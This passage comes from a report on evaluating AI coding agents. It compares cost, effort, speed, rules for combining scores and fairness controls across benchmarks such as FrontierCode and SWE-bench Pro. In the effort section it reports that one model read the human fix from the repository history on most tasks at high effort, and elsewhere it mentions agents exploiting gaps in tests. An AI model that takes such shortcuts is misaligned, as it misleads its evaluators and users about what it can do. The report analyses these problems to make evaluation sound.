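| Claude Opus 5, low | 57 | $2.18 | 9.5 | 5.2 | $3.82 |
| Claude Opus 5, medium | 62 | $3.14 | 12.2 | 7.9 | $5.06 |
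| Claude Opus 5, high | 63 | $3.80 | 13.4 | 9.7 | $6.03 |
| Claude Opus 5, extra high | 67 | $8.23 | 23.6 | 21.8 | $12.28 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum | 66 | $8.95 | 23.7 | 23.9 | $13.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 54 | $1.72 | 3.7 | 3.2 | $3.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 64 | $4.14 | 6.3 | 8.1 | $6.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 67 | $7.08 | 10.2 | 13.2 | $10.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, maximum | 59 | $0.31 | 8.0 | 15.5 | $0.53 |
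| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 38 | $2.01 | 13.5 | 8.5 | $5.29 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33 | $1.19 | 41.0 | 11.5 | $3.61 |

The GPT models ran in Codex CLI and the others in Claude Code. Claude Opus 5 at extra-high effort and GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort scored the same on the index, but Opus took more than twice as long. Kimi K2.6 was cheap but the slowest. Sonnet 4.6 cost slightly less per task than Opus 5 at low effort, but more per success.

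FrontierSWE allows much longer runs. Its second version, from September 2026, has 34 tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another programming language. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, each model attempts every task five times, with up to 20 hours per attempt, for a total of up to 3,400 hours per model. The leaderboard gives the mean score, the best and worst of the five attempts, and the average cost and wall-clock time per task. All models run at maximum effort, so readers can't tell whether a cheaper setting would have done as well. On the first version, agents worked for an average of 11 hours per task, according to Prime Intellect, which helped build one of the tasks.

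A few trials can cost far more than the average. Trials in *SWE-Marathon* used 27.2 million tokens on average, but the largest used 877 million. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* cites a 2026 study which found that token use can also vary up to thirtyfold between runs of the same model on the same task. Evaluators should therefore publish the median and the spread as well as the mean.

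### Whether more effort helps

In Artificial Analysis' figures, higher effort usually raised the index, but with diminishing returns. For Opus 5, going from low to medium effort added five points for about a dollar per task. Going from high to extra high added four points for $4.43, and the maximum setting cost even more with no gain. On DeepSWE, the component with large programming tasks, Opus 5 scored 63% at both medium and maximum effort. The improvement at higher settings came from command-line work and questions about code.

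*BeyondSWE* (2026) found that, across runs, success rises with token use at first, then flattens or falls. The 2026 token study also found the highest accuracy at moderate token use. Agents use the most tokens on the tasks that are hardest for them, so neither result shows that using more tokens lowers success. Varying the effort setting on a fixed set of tasks, as Artificial Analysis did, is a better test.

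Extra time can also improve one quality of an agent's work more than another. In *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026), agents wrote tests that replace parts of a program with simple stand-ins. With more time, many more of their tests ran, but the stand-ins' accuracy in imitating the original parts did not improve as much.

### Whether falling prices make cost figures useless

A published cost may be wrong within months because prices change. When Anthropic replaced Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it cut the prices of new input and output by 20% and the price of cached input by 60%. The $4.14 trial in the earlier example would have cost $7.60 at the old prices, so the cut made it 46% cheaper. A trial that consisted mostly of output would have become only about 20% cheaper. A price cut can therefore change which of two agents costs less. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026)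 puts the saving on typical work at 40%, which also reflects lower token use.

Prices change, so dollar figures from different months shouldn't be compared directly, but cost is still worth measuring. If evaluators publish the number of uncached input, cached input and output tokens, anyone can apply today's prices to an old run. Artificial Analysis uses current prices and, since November, current measurements of how often each model's input comes from the cache. Its cost figures can therefore change without a new run, so anyone who quotes them should give the date.

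Cost differences between agents are also often much larger than a price cut. In the summer figures, GPT-5.6 Luna at maximum effort scored 59 for $0.31 per task, and Claude Opus 4.8 at extra-high effort scored 58 for $5.67. A 40% price cut would still leave Opus about eleven times as expensive as Luna. Cheaper tokens also don't reduce the time a programmer spends reviewing failed patches.

### How fast the agent's program runs

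The simplest way to test a program's speed is to put a time or memory limit in a hidden test. In the shop example, a test could require the application to export a million orders within ten seconds, using at most 500 megabytes of memory. An export that compares every order with every other one would pass a test with ten orders but fail this one, because it would need about half a trillion comparisons.

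A time limit does not distinguish a two-second export from a nine-second one if both finish within it. A program that runs close to the limit may also pass on one machine and fail on another. To make this less likely, an evaluator can time a reference solution on the same machine, set the limit at several times that figure, and repeat the measurement.

Some benchmarks score speed directly. *SWE-fficiency* (2025) has 498 tasks from nine Python libraries for data analysis and scientific computing. The agent gets the code and an example of slow use, and has to make it faster without failing the project's tests. *PerfAgent* (2026), which uses this benchmark and a similar one called GSO, defines the score as

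$$SR = \frac{\text{Speedup}_{\text{agent}}}{\text{Speedup}_{\text{human}}}.$$

If the human expert cut a job from ten seconds to two and the agent cut it to four, their speedups are 5 and 2.5, and the ratio of the agent's speedup to the expert's is 0.5. An agent that changes nothing has a speedup of 1 and a ratio of 0.2 on this task, so a low ratio may mean almost no improvement.

In November 2025, agents averaged less than 0.23 on *SWE-fficiency*, but that result is probably out of date. Anthropic reports that, in its own test on one web application, Opus 5.5 cut loading times in 39 of 40 attempts. More recent benchmarks include *AutoLab* (2026), which scores program runtime and other measures on a continuous scale and gives agents 2 to 12 hours. FrontierSWE has a separate score for performance tasks.

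A plausible optimisation is easy to mistake for a real one unless its effect is measured. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 65 Java tasks in which about a third of the plausible patches brought no measurable gain. It also cites a study in which an agent's success rate on 81 performance bugs rose from 3% to 20% when the agent had to time its own fix. These measurements add to the agent's working time, so it may need longer to produce a faster program.

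## Combining the measures

An evaluator who has measured success, rule adherence, bloat, time and cost still has to decide which agent did better. If one agent is ahead on every measure, it did better. Otherwise the evaluator has to combine the measures. There are five common ways to do this, and the choice can change which agent wins.

### Weighted sums

The simplest method is to put every measure on the same scale, multiply each by a weight and add the results. If $x_m$ is an agent's result on measure $m$ and $w_m$ is the weight of that measure, the composite score is

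$$W = \sum_m w_m x_m, \qquad \sum_m w_m = 1.$$

ProjDevBench gives each agent an execution score and a code review score. Its 20 problems come from a website that automatically tests computer science students' programs. Agents build complete projects, such as a bookstore management system or an interpreter for the language BASIC, mostly in C++. The execution score is the share of test points earned, and some tests are worth more points than others. The code review score covers broken rules and programs that exploit gaps in the tests. Scripts check the explicit rules and a language model checks the rest. The model agreed with people who judged the same submissions on 85% of the yes-or-no questions about broken rules.

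Lu and colleagues weight execution at 80% and code review at 20%. The table below shows five of their 16 combinations of harness and model, from February 2026, with an added column for equal weights.

| Agent | Execution | Code review | 80/20 | 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 76.73 | 82.31 | 77.85 | 79.52 |
| Cursor with Gemini 3 Pro | 72.52 | 86.51 | 75.32 | 79.52 |
| Augment with GPT-5 | 72.13 | 73.26 | 72.35 | 72.70 |
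| Augment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.06 | 86.28 | 70.10 | 76.17 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.76 | 89.31 | 68.87 | 76.54 |

In the Augment harness, GPT-5 leads Sonnet 4.5 by about two points at the published weights and trails by more than three at equal weights. GPT-5 is 6.07 points ahead on execution and 13.02 behind on code review, so the two tie when the execution weight is

$$w = \frac{13.02}{13.02 + 6.07} \approx 0.68.$$

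Lu and colleagues chose a weight of 80% to prioritize working code. A weight of 65% would also prioritize it but would put Sonnet 4.5 ahead. With equal weights, Augment with GPT-5 falls from third to ninth of the 16 combinations. The published lead is also small for a benchmark of this size. Each agent attempted each problem once, and the execution score on a single problem can move the total by up to four points.

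A weighted sum also lets a good result on one measure make up for a bad one on another. On the problems that start from an empty directory, Codex with Sonnet 4.5 scored 31.88 on execution. Its code review score of 83.23 raised the total to 42.15, so about 40% of its points came from following rules in programs that mostly failed their tests. Those points are worth little if a project has to work before its tidiness matters.

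A measure's stated weight can also differ from its actual influence on the combined score. In GameASG-Bench, the agents' pass rates on source checks were all within two points of each other, so even with a weight of 20%, that measure could add no more than 0.4 points to the gap between two agents.

### Blockers followed by a weighted score

To stop tidy code from making up for broken code, an evaluator can make some criteria *blockers*. A submission that fails any blocker gets zero, and the others get a weighted score. For task $i$, let $K_i$ be the set of all criteria and $B_i$ the blockers among them. If $I_{ij}$ is 1 when the submission meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, and the weights $w_{ij}$ add up to 1, the score is

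$$Q_i = \Bigl(\prod_{j \in B_i} I_{ij}\Bigr) \sum_{j \in K_i} w_{ij} I_{ij}.$$

FrontierCode, which the company Cognition introduced in June 2026, is based on this rule. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote tasks for their own repositories, spending more than 40 hours on each task, and decided which criteria a patch had to meet before they would merge it. The criteria fall into six categories.

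| What FrontierCode checks | How |
|---|---|
| Behavioural correctness | Hidden tests. For open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts the tests to details such as the names the agent chose. |
| Regression safety | Commands that must finish without an error |
| Mechanical cleanliness | The project's build, linting and style commands, which must also finish without an error |
| Correctness of the agent's tests | The agent's tests must fail on the original code. |
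| Scope | Limits on which files the patch may touch, how large it may be and where in a file it may make changes |
| Code quality | A language model reviews the patch against written instructions. |

Checking that the agent's tests fail on the original, broken code catches tests that assert nothing, since those would pass. This check isn't sufficient by itself, because a test that imports a new function also fails on the original code, where the function doesn't exist, regardless of what the test asserts.

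A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, so every blocker is very important, including the debatable ones. One task asks the agent to send every warning in a C++ project through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. For multi-line messages, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way, but a later change to `LOG_WARNING()` would affect only the first line, so the maintainer made this a blocker and the patch scores zero. Another maintainer might have merged it with a comment. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that their own projects had already merged.

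Cognition tries to find unfair criteria before adding a task to the benchmark. Each task's author writes a valid solution that differs from the reference and checks that it passes, then tries to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong one. This reduces the problem but can't remove it, and good solutions are more likely to be rejected when there are more blockers, as there are under strict success. If each blocker wrongly rejects 2% of good solutions, independently of the others, going from 10 blockers to 14 raises the share of good solutions that get zero from 18% to 25%.

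Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) increased the number of blocking criteria by 43%. The new tasks are also larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. These are the scores of the eight models that Cognition compares on both versions, each at its best reasoning effort.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
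| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The gap between the best and worst model grew from 11 points to 28, so the new version separates them much better. Some of the added criteria test "thoroughness", meaning requirements an agent could infer even though the task text doesn't state them. For example, the text may describe a bug in one place when it also exists in another. Cognition includes unstated requirements on purpose, although the engineers who repaired SWE-bench Pro treated them as the most common fault in its tasks. This is fair only if a competent programmer would infer the requirement from the codebase,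 and outsiders can't easily check that because Cognition decided at launch to keep the tasks private.

Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells the coding agent Devin and trains SWE-2, which Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promoted with its score on FrontierCode 1.1. However, SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth of the eight models on the new version. Cognition built SWE-2 from Kimi K3, which also did badly on the new tasks, and SWE-2's lead over Kimi K3 hardly changed (5.8 points before, 6.2 after). The weakness of the base model is therefore a simpler explanation for the drop than SWE-2 being too closely fitted to the old version.

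A blocker-based score also combines how often an agent clears the blockers with how good its work is when it does, and a reader may want to know these separately. An agent that clears the blockers on 90% of tasks with an average quality of 0.5 scores 45%, as does one that clears them on 50% with an average quality of 0.9. Cognition therefore also reports a pass rate, but Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, where many readers will see the results, shows only the score.

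### All-or-nothing success

Strict success turns every criterion into a blocker and drops the weighted score. It can include measures of quality if each one has a threshold. If $x_{im}$ is the result on measure $m$ for task $i$, and $c_m$ is 1 when that result meets the threshold and 0 otherwise, the share of successful tasks is

$$T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \prod_{m} c_m(x_{im}).$$

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) calls such a success a "tasteful solve". Its task texts resemble messages from a colleague, so they leave out many details that a hidden test might depend on. To pass, a submission has to meet six requirements:

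- It passes the fixed tests.
- It passes further tests that another agent adapts to the submission, following instructions from experts.
- It scores above 0.5 on a rubric.
- Its bloat figure is below 2×, presumably relative to a reference solution.
- It scores more than 2 out of 5 for following the codebase's practices.
- It scores more than 2 out of 5 for "relative taste".

In mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 24.0%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5 with 19.4% and GPT-5.5 with 16.0%. A later overview from Snorkel AI shows Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 34.7%.

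That tie shows that the method discards information a developer would need. One of the four models might fail mostly on the tests and another mostly on bloat. Thresholds also treat very different submissions as equal. A patch with a bloat figure of 1.9 counts as much as one with 1.0, while a patch with 2.1 does not count at all, so a developer who optimises for this score has no reason to go far below the limit.

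An all-or-nothing measure of success suits a user who wants to merge patches without editing them, because any serious fault then means more work. It is less suitable for a user who plans to revise the patch. Deleting some surplus lines takes a few minutes, while fixing a wrong design may take a day, but either fault makes the task a failure.

### One measure with a floor on another

An evaluator can also set a minimum for one measure and rank agents by another. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents*, use this idea to improve instruction files automatically. Their system keeps a pool of five candidate files, has a language model write 20 variants in each round, tests all of them on coding tasks and keeps the best five. The aim is short code at low cost without a loss of correctness. If $r$ is an instruction file, $V(r)$ the share of tasks solved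 with it, and $E(r)$ and $C(r)$ are average scores for short code and low cost, the problem is

$$\max_r \; E(r) + C(r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(r) \ge \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the floor.

In practice, Jiang and colleagues replaced the floor with a penalty. They score each file by

$$S(r) = -L(r) - 3000 \cdot \max\bigl(0,\; V_0 - V(r)\bigr),$$

where $L(r)$ is the average length of the code in characters and $V_0$ is the share of tasks solved without any instruction file. Losing one percentage point of correctness therefore costs as much as 30 extra characters. This is a weighted sum again, with no correctness level that a file must reach.

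The difference shows in one of their test results. On HumanEval, GPT-4.1 mini in a simple harness solved 97% of the problems without instructions, in 812 characters on average. With the evolved instructions it solved 93%, in 135 characters. The penalty for the lost four points is 120, so by this formula the evolved file scores −255 and no file scores −812. A floor of 97% would have rejected the evolved file. (Jiang and colleagues evolved the instructions on another benchmark, so they did not select the file on these numbers.)

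Usually, though, correctness did not fall. In ten repeated evaluations on BigCodeBench, the same model solved 50.2% of the tasks with or without the evolved instructions, which cut average length from 1,028 characters to 794. Measures left out of the formula could still get worse. On 100 tasks from a smaller version of SWE-bench, the evolved file shortened the code by a third but raised the average working time from 131 seconds to 297.

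Buyers can use a minimum score to choose an agent. The Kotlin programming language project (2026) tests agents on Kotlin tasks and publishes several measures side by side. These seven setups had the highest resolve rates on 20 November 2026.

| Agent | Resolve rate | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 75.3% | $0.84 | 9.2 |
| Claude Code with Fable 5.1 | 73.7% | $2.64 | 11.4 |
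| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 70.7% | $3.13 | 6.2 |
| Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.0% | $0.55 | 6.2 |
| Junie with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna | 69.7% | $0.35 | 9.3 |
| Codex with GPT-6.1 Terra | 68.3% | $0.36 | 7.0 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 | 68.0% | $0.22 | 3.8 |

The cheapest of these agents with a resolve rate of at least 70% is GPT-6.1 Sol. With a floor of 69% it is Junie, and with 68% it is Sonnet 5.5. Junie costs 36% less than Sol and misses the 70% floor by 0.3 points, a gap that could easily be chance. A floor works best when it comes from a real requirement, such as the longest time that users will wait. If the floor is arbitrary, the buyer should check whether a small change to it would lead to a different choice.

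### Agents that no other agent beats

The four methods so far all require somebody to choose weights or thresholds. It is possible to go some way without them. One agent *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one:

$$a \succ b \iff x_m(a) \ge x_m(b) \text{ for all } m, \text{ and } x_m(a) > x_m(b) \text{ for some } m,$$

with the sign reversed for measures such as cost, where less is better. The agents that nobody dominates form the *Pareto frontier*, and the evaluator simply lists them.

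In tests on Ruby on Rails, a framework for web applications, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each solved 58 of 63 runs. Fable 5.1 cost $75 in total and took a median of 5.4 minutes, while Opus 5 cost $120 and took 9.7 minutes. No weighting of these three measures would rank Opus 5 above Fable 5.1.

On ProjDevBench, only three of the 16 combinations remain: Codex with GPT-5, Cursor with Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. Cursor with Gemini beats the other 13 on both execution and code review. Those 13 include the two Augment combinations whose order depends on the weights, so a buyer who can choose any of the 16 doesn't need to rank those two.

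The frontier grows as the evaluator adds measures. On resolve rate and cost alone, it includes four of the seven Kotlin setups (Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Junie and Sonnet 5.5). Adding working time brings in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra, leaving out only Fable 5.1. With enough measures, nearly every agent is best at something. Even an agent that submits nothing would be on the frontier, since no other agent could cost less or leave fewer unneeded lines.

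Small differences can also keep an agent on the list. GPT-6 Astra is there only because its resolution rate was 0.7 points higher than that of GPT-6.1 Sol, which took the same time and cost less than a fifth as much. If that lead is due to chance, Astra should not be on the list.

A frontier can still contain good options that no weighted sum would select. GPT-6.1 Sol is an example when agents are judged only by resolve rate and cost. It scores higher than Opus 5.5 only if saving a dollar per task is worth more than 18 points of resolve rate, and higher than Junie only if saving a dollar is worth less than 1.5 points. These conditions can't both hold, so Sol never has the highest weighted sum. But it is the best choice for the buyer with a 70% floor.

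### Measuring quality only on successes

Any method of combining the measures needs inputs that are comparable across agents. Quality measures often aren't, because evaluators take them only on successful submissions, and each agent succeeds on a different set of tasks. Evaluators leave out failed submissions because it makes little sense to count surplus lines in a patch that doesn't work.

In an invented example with 100 tasks, Agent A solves 60 easy tasks with 10 excess lines in each. Agent B solves the same 60 with 8 excess lines in each, and 30 hard tasks with 40 in each.

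| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 60 | 90 |
| Mean excess lines on the 60 easy tasks | 10 | 8 |
| Mean excess lines on the 30 hard tasks | None solved | 40 |
| Mean excess lines on all solved tasks | 10 | 18.7 |

Agent B wrote leaner code than agent A on every task that both solved. B's overall average of $(60 \times 8 + 30 \times 40)/90 \approx 18.7$ makes it appear almost twice as bloated as A only because B also solved tasks that A could not.

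*SWE-NFI*, which asks agents to improve existing Python code without changing what it does, has this problem. Its 188 tasks come from changes merged into real projects, and its 92 automatic rules cover five aspects of quality, such as documentation and the use of outdated library functions. Each aspect's score is the change in the share of its rules that the code follows. *SWE-NFI* computes these scores only for runs where the code passes checks that it still behaves correctly.

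| Agent | Runs that pass the behaviour checks | Mean gain on library rules |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek | 11.5% | 2.1 points |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 Codex | 64.8% | 1.6 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.0% | 1.4 |
| Human reference | 100% | 1.1 |

The agent with the highest gain broke or failed to preserve the code in almost nine runs out of ten. Its average gain may cover only the tasks where a safe improvement was easy, while the human average covers every task. If its failed runs counted as no gain, and its pass rate on the library tasks was close to its overall rate, its gain would be about 0.24 points, compared with about 1.0 for both Codex and Claude Code. Even 0.24 would be too favorable, because broken code is worse than unimproved code. The gains are also small, since obeying one more of the 22 library rules adds 4.5 points.

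The same thing happens in Jiang and colleagues' results, because they average code length only over correct solutions. On the 100 tasks from the smaller SWE-bench, a competing method for optimising prompts produced the shortest code, at 5.4 lines, but solved only 8% of the tasks. Their own method averaged 5.7 lines and solved 34%. The 0.3-line difference is almost no evidence of which method writes leaner code.

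An evaluator can compare agents only on tasks that they all solved, so that differences in which tasks each one solved don't skew the comparison. This works well for two agents, but in a group of ten, one weak agent can shrink the shared set to a handful of easy tasks. Comparing them in pairs keeps more of the data, but each pair then has its own set of tasks, so A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. Results are easier to interpret when they are reported separately for each difficulty level, with the levels fixed in advance.

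Another option is to average the score over all attempted tasks, counting failures as zero, as FrontierCode does. Suppose each solved task in the invented example earns one point, minus 0.01 for every excess line. Agent A gets $60 \times 0.90 = 54$ points and agent B gets $60 \times 0.92 + 30 \times 0.60 = 73.2$. This correctly ranks B above A, but the evaluator has had to decide that a hundred excess lines cancel out a solved task.

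### The argument over a single number

Some combination rules end in one number per agent, which is what most leaderboards rank by. The argument against relying on such a number has four premises:

1. To combine measures, somebody has to decide how much of one is worth how much of another.
2. Users reasonably disagree about that.
3. The ranking of the agents depends on it.
4. A reader who sees only the combined number can't undo the choice.

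It follows that a single number will mislead some readers about which agent is best for them.

The first premise holds even for scores without visible weights. A resolve rate gives adherence, bloat and cost a weight of zero, so switching to it is still a choice of weights. The second premise is also hard to deny. Someone who will maintain code for years has much more reason to care about its structure than a programmer writing a prototype to throw away next week. In SWE-IF's comparison with human votes, adherence helped predict preferences for practical tasks but not for contest problems.

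The third premise is only partly true. When one agent dominates another, no weights can reverse their order. On ProjDevBench, Codex with GPT-5 stays first for any execution weight above about 50%, although the order below it changes a lot. Weights matter most when agents have different strengths but similar totals. In those cases the evaluator can work out where the order flips, as with the 0.68 above.

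The fourth argument depends on what the evaluator publishes. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra has the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, with 166 against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On the software engineering part, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Somebody choosing a coding model by the overall index would pick the wrong one, but Epoch AI publishes both figures, so a careful reader can avoid the mistake. The argument therefore works against publishing the combined score alone, but has much less force when the parts appear next to it.

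Defenders of a single number reply that people have to act on these results. A company choosing one agent has to trade one measure against another, and a list of six undominated setups out of seven barely narrows its choice. It might then fall back on the resolve rate, which would be a worse composite than a carefully designed one. Training also needs a single number. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to earn a higher reward, and a system like Jiang and colleagues' can keep the best five files only if it can rank them.

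The reply is right that every decision needs a ranking, but different buyers don't need the same one. With the parts published, each can calculate its own. Suppose a failed task costs a company $h$ dollars of a programmer's time. If an agent costs $c$ dollars per task and resolves a share $R$ of them, the expected cost per task is

$$c + (1 - R)\,h .$$

With the Kotlin figures and $h = 5$, Sonnet 5.5 is the cheapest at $1.82 per task. With $h = 10$, Opus 5.5 is the cheapest at $3.31. The result is a weighted sum, but the weight is a cost that each company can estimate and set for itself.

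Developers do have to choose one formula for training, and the model may then improve on that formula while getting worse on whatever it leaves out, as happened with working time in Jiang and colleagues' test. Evaluators therefore need measures that the developer did not optimise for. On FrontierCode 1.1, Cognition's own benchmark, its model SWE-2 scored 50.0% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50.9%. On Terminal-Bench 4, which Cognition reported in the same announcement, SWE-2 scored 27.3% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The two benchmarks contain different kinds of tasks, so this is not evidence that Cognition trained SWE-2 towards its own benchmark. But a buyer who saw only the FrontierCode scores would think the two models were nearly equal.

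## What a fair comparison must hold fixed and report

Even a sensible formula can lead to the wrong choice of agent if the agents worked under different conditions. Two teams testing the same model on the same benchmark can get scores nearly ten points apart because they used different harnesses. Permissions, machines and task wording also affect scores, and chance adds a few more points of difference.

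### The harness

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives an example from the original SWE-bench Pro, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Liu and Han object that most such comparisons use a single run in each harness, so nobody knows how much of the gap is chance. When they reran an unchanged setup on 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, typically 13% of the tasks switched between pass and fail. The figure was also 13% when they changed the harness, and 26% when they changed the model.

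They did find large effects for some pairs of model and harness. With Qwen3.8-27B, the harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two on a larger set of tasks, apparently because it doesn't continue a response that the length limit cuts off. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. Dan and colleagues saw a similar pattern on the repaired SWE-bench Pro, where GLM-5.3's score varied by 0.9 points across three harnesses and Kimi K3's by 1.7, but Inkling's varied by 7.5.

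The harness matters more when the model can read only a little text at a time. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited an agent's context to 20,480 tokens. The agent solved 43 of 169 tasks when the harness kept the full conversation, and 72 when it shortened old tool results and intervened if the agent got stuck. A poor connection between the harness and the benchmark can lower the score even more. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

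Coding agents can differ far more in token use than in success. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates differed by at most 8 points, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Some of that gap may exist because the harnesses count tokens differently.

To compare models, an evaluator should run them all in the same harness, and preferably repeat the comparison in a second one in case the first suits one model better. To compare products, the evaluator should run each model in the harness that customers would use, and attribute the result to the model and harness together.

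### The wording of the request

Benchmark tasks usually come with a detailed description, while programmers often write only a line or two. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 real requests to coding agents with the task texts of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Of the real requests, 88% contained little more than the problem itself, compared with 7% of the benchmark texts.

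The researchers rewrote 381 tasks to match the real requests and ran seven models three times on each version. Every model's resolve rate fell by 4.0 to 8.0 points, with an average drop of 6.4. The informal tone made no significant difference, but the missing information did. For bug fixes, leaving out what the program should do lowered the resolve rate by 8.0 points on average in the four models tested. For feature requests, leaving out the reason for the feature lowered it by 3.4 points. Leaving out the steps for reproducing a bug made no measurable difference.

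Some rankings also changed, with MiMo V2.5 Pro rising from fourth to second. This is weaker evidence, because the models in second to fifth place started within 1.7 points of each other. Kim and colleagues report a significant shift of 3.7 points between MiMo V2.5 Pro and Qwen3.7 Plus, but their published resolve rates give a shift of only 1.5 points.

The hidden tests may account for part of the 6.4-point drop. They come from the original developers' fix, and a shorter request leaves more room for reasonable solutions that fail them. A real user could also answer the agent's questions, which this set-up didn't allow. The study left out the strongest models of the time, so the drop for those models is unknown.

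### Reasoning effort and permissions

Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they work before they answer. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) raised GPT-5.6 Sol from high to extra-high effort on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. The model solved five tasks it had failed before and failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73. Each task ran only once per setting, so the drop doesn't show that extra effort did harm. In a separate test with four runs per task, such reversals were about as common as expected by chance.

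*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) compared low with extra-high effort on hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Extra-high effort cost 2.4 to 4.5 times as much. In the main comparison, it solved six tasks that low effort failed and failed one that low effort solved, a difference that was not statistically significant. Evaluators can't always hold effort fixed because, according to Epoch AI, some harnesses set or adjust it themselves. When that happens, evaluators should report the effort level as unknown.

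Effort can also change how an agent uses its permissions. In the original SWE-bench Pro, the repository's history could contain the human fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted the network, its score at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 44 tasks, which would make the drop eight tasks. When agents have open access to the history and network, comparing effort settings therefore partly measures how persistently they look for the existing fix.

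Permissions can also change the gap between two models, as they did in Cursor's comparison of its own model with Claude Opus.

### Machines, time limits and versions

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model in one harness under six resource settings. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the model scored 6 points higher with no limits than when the system stopped any container that exceeded its recommended resources. Raising the limits to as much as three times the recommended resources mostly prevented crashes on tasks the agent would have failed anyway. Raising them further let the agent solve tasks in ways that tighter limits had made impossible.

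A memory limit can also favour one model over another. In one statistics task, some models first install several large libraries, which uses up the memory under a tight limit. Others write the mathematics themselves and need much less. SWE-bench tasks are less demanding, and five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the evaluator has documented and matched the set-ups. It has also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the servers are busier at some hours, though it hasn't measured this. Alternating the agents' trials over the same hours would spread the effect evenly between them.

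Time limits can reorder a leaderboard too, as the results for the slow model Hunyuan hy4 showed.

Scores from different versions of a benchmark aren't comparable, even if the name is the same. Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks for version 2.1, after which agents solved several that none had solved before. In the original SWE-bench Pro, 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 failed because the grading script could not install the hidden tests over a file that the agent had edited. No runs failed for that reason in the repaired version.

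### Repeated runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve setups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. Each setup's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The results still varied with the temperature set to zero, which should remove the randomness from a model's choice of words.

Repeated runs allow three measures of success. Suppose an agent attempts each of $N$ tasks $m$ times and succeeds $c_i$ times on task $i$. Its mean success is the average of $c_i/m$. The other two measures estimate how often at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and how often all $k$ do. For task $i$, they are

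$$\text{at least one}_i = 1 - \binom{m-c_i}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}, \qquad \text{all}_i = \binom{c_i}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k},$$

and the agent's score on each measure is the average over the $N$ tasks.

Here is an invented example with four tasks, five runs of each, and $k = 2$.

| Task | Successful runs | Mean success | At least one of two | Both of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
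| 2 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 90% | 30% |
| 3 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| 4 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 45% | 57.5% | 32.5% |

For task 2, there are ten ways to pick two of the five runs. One pair contains only failures and three contain only successes, so 90% of pairs have at least one success and 30% have two.

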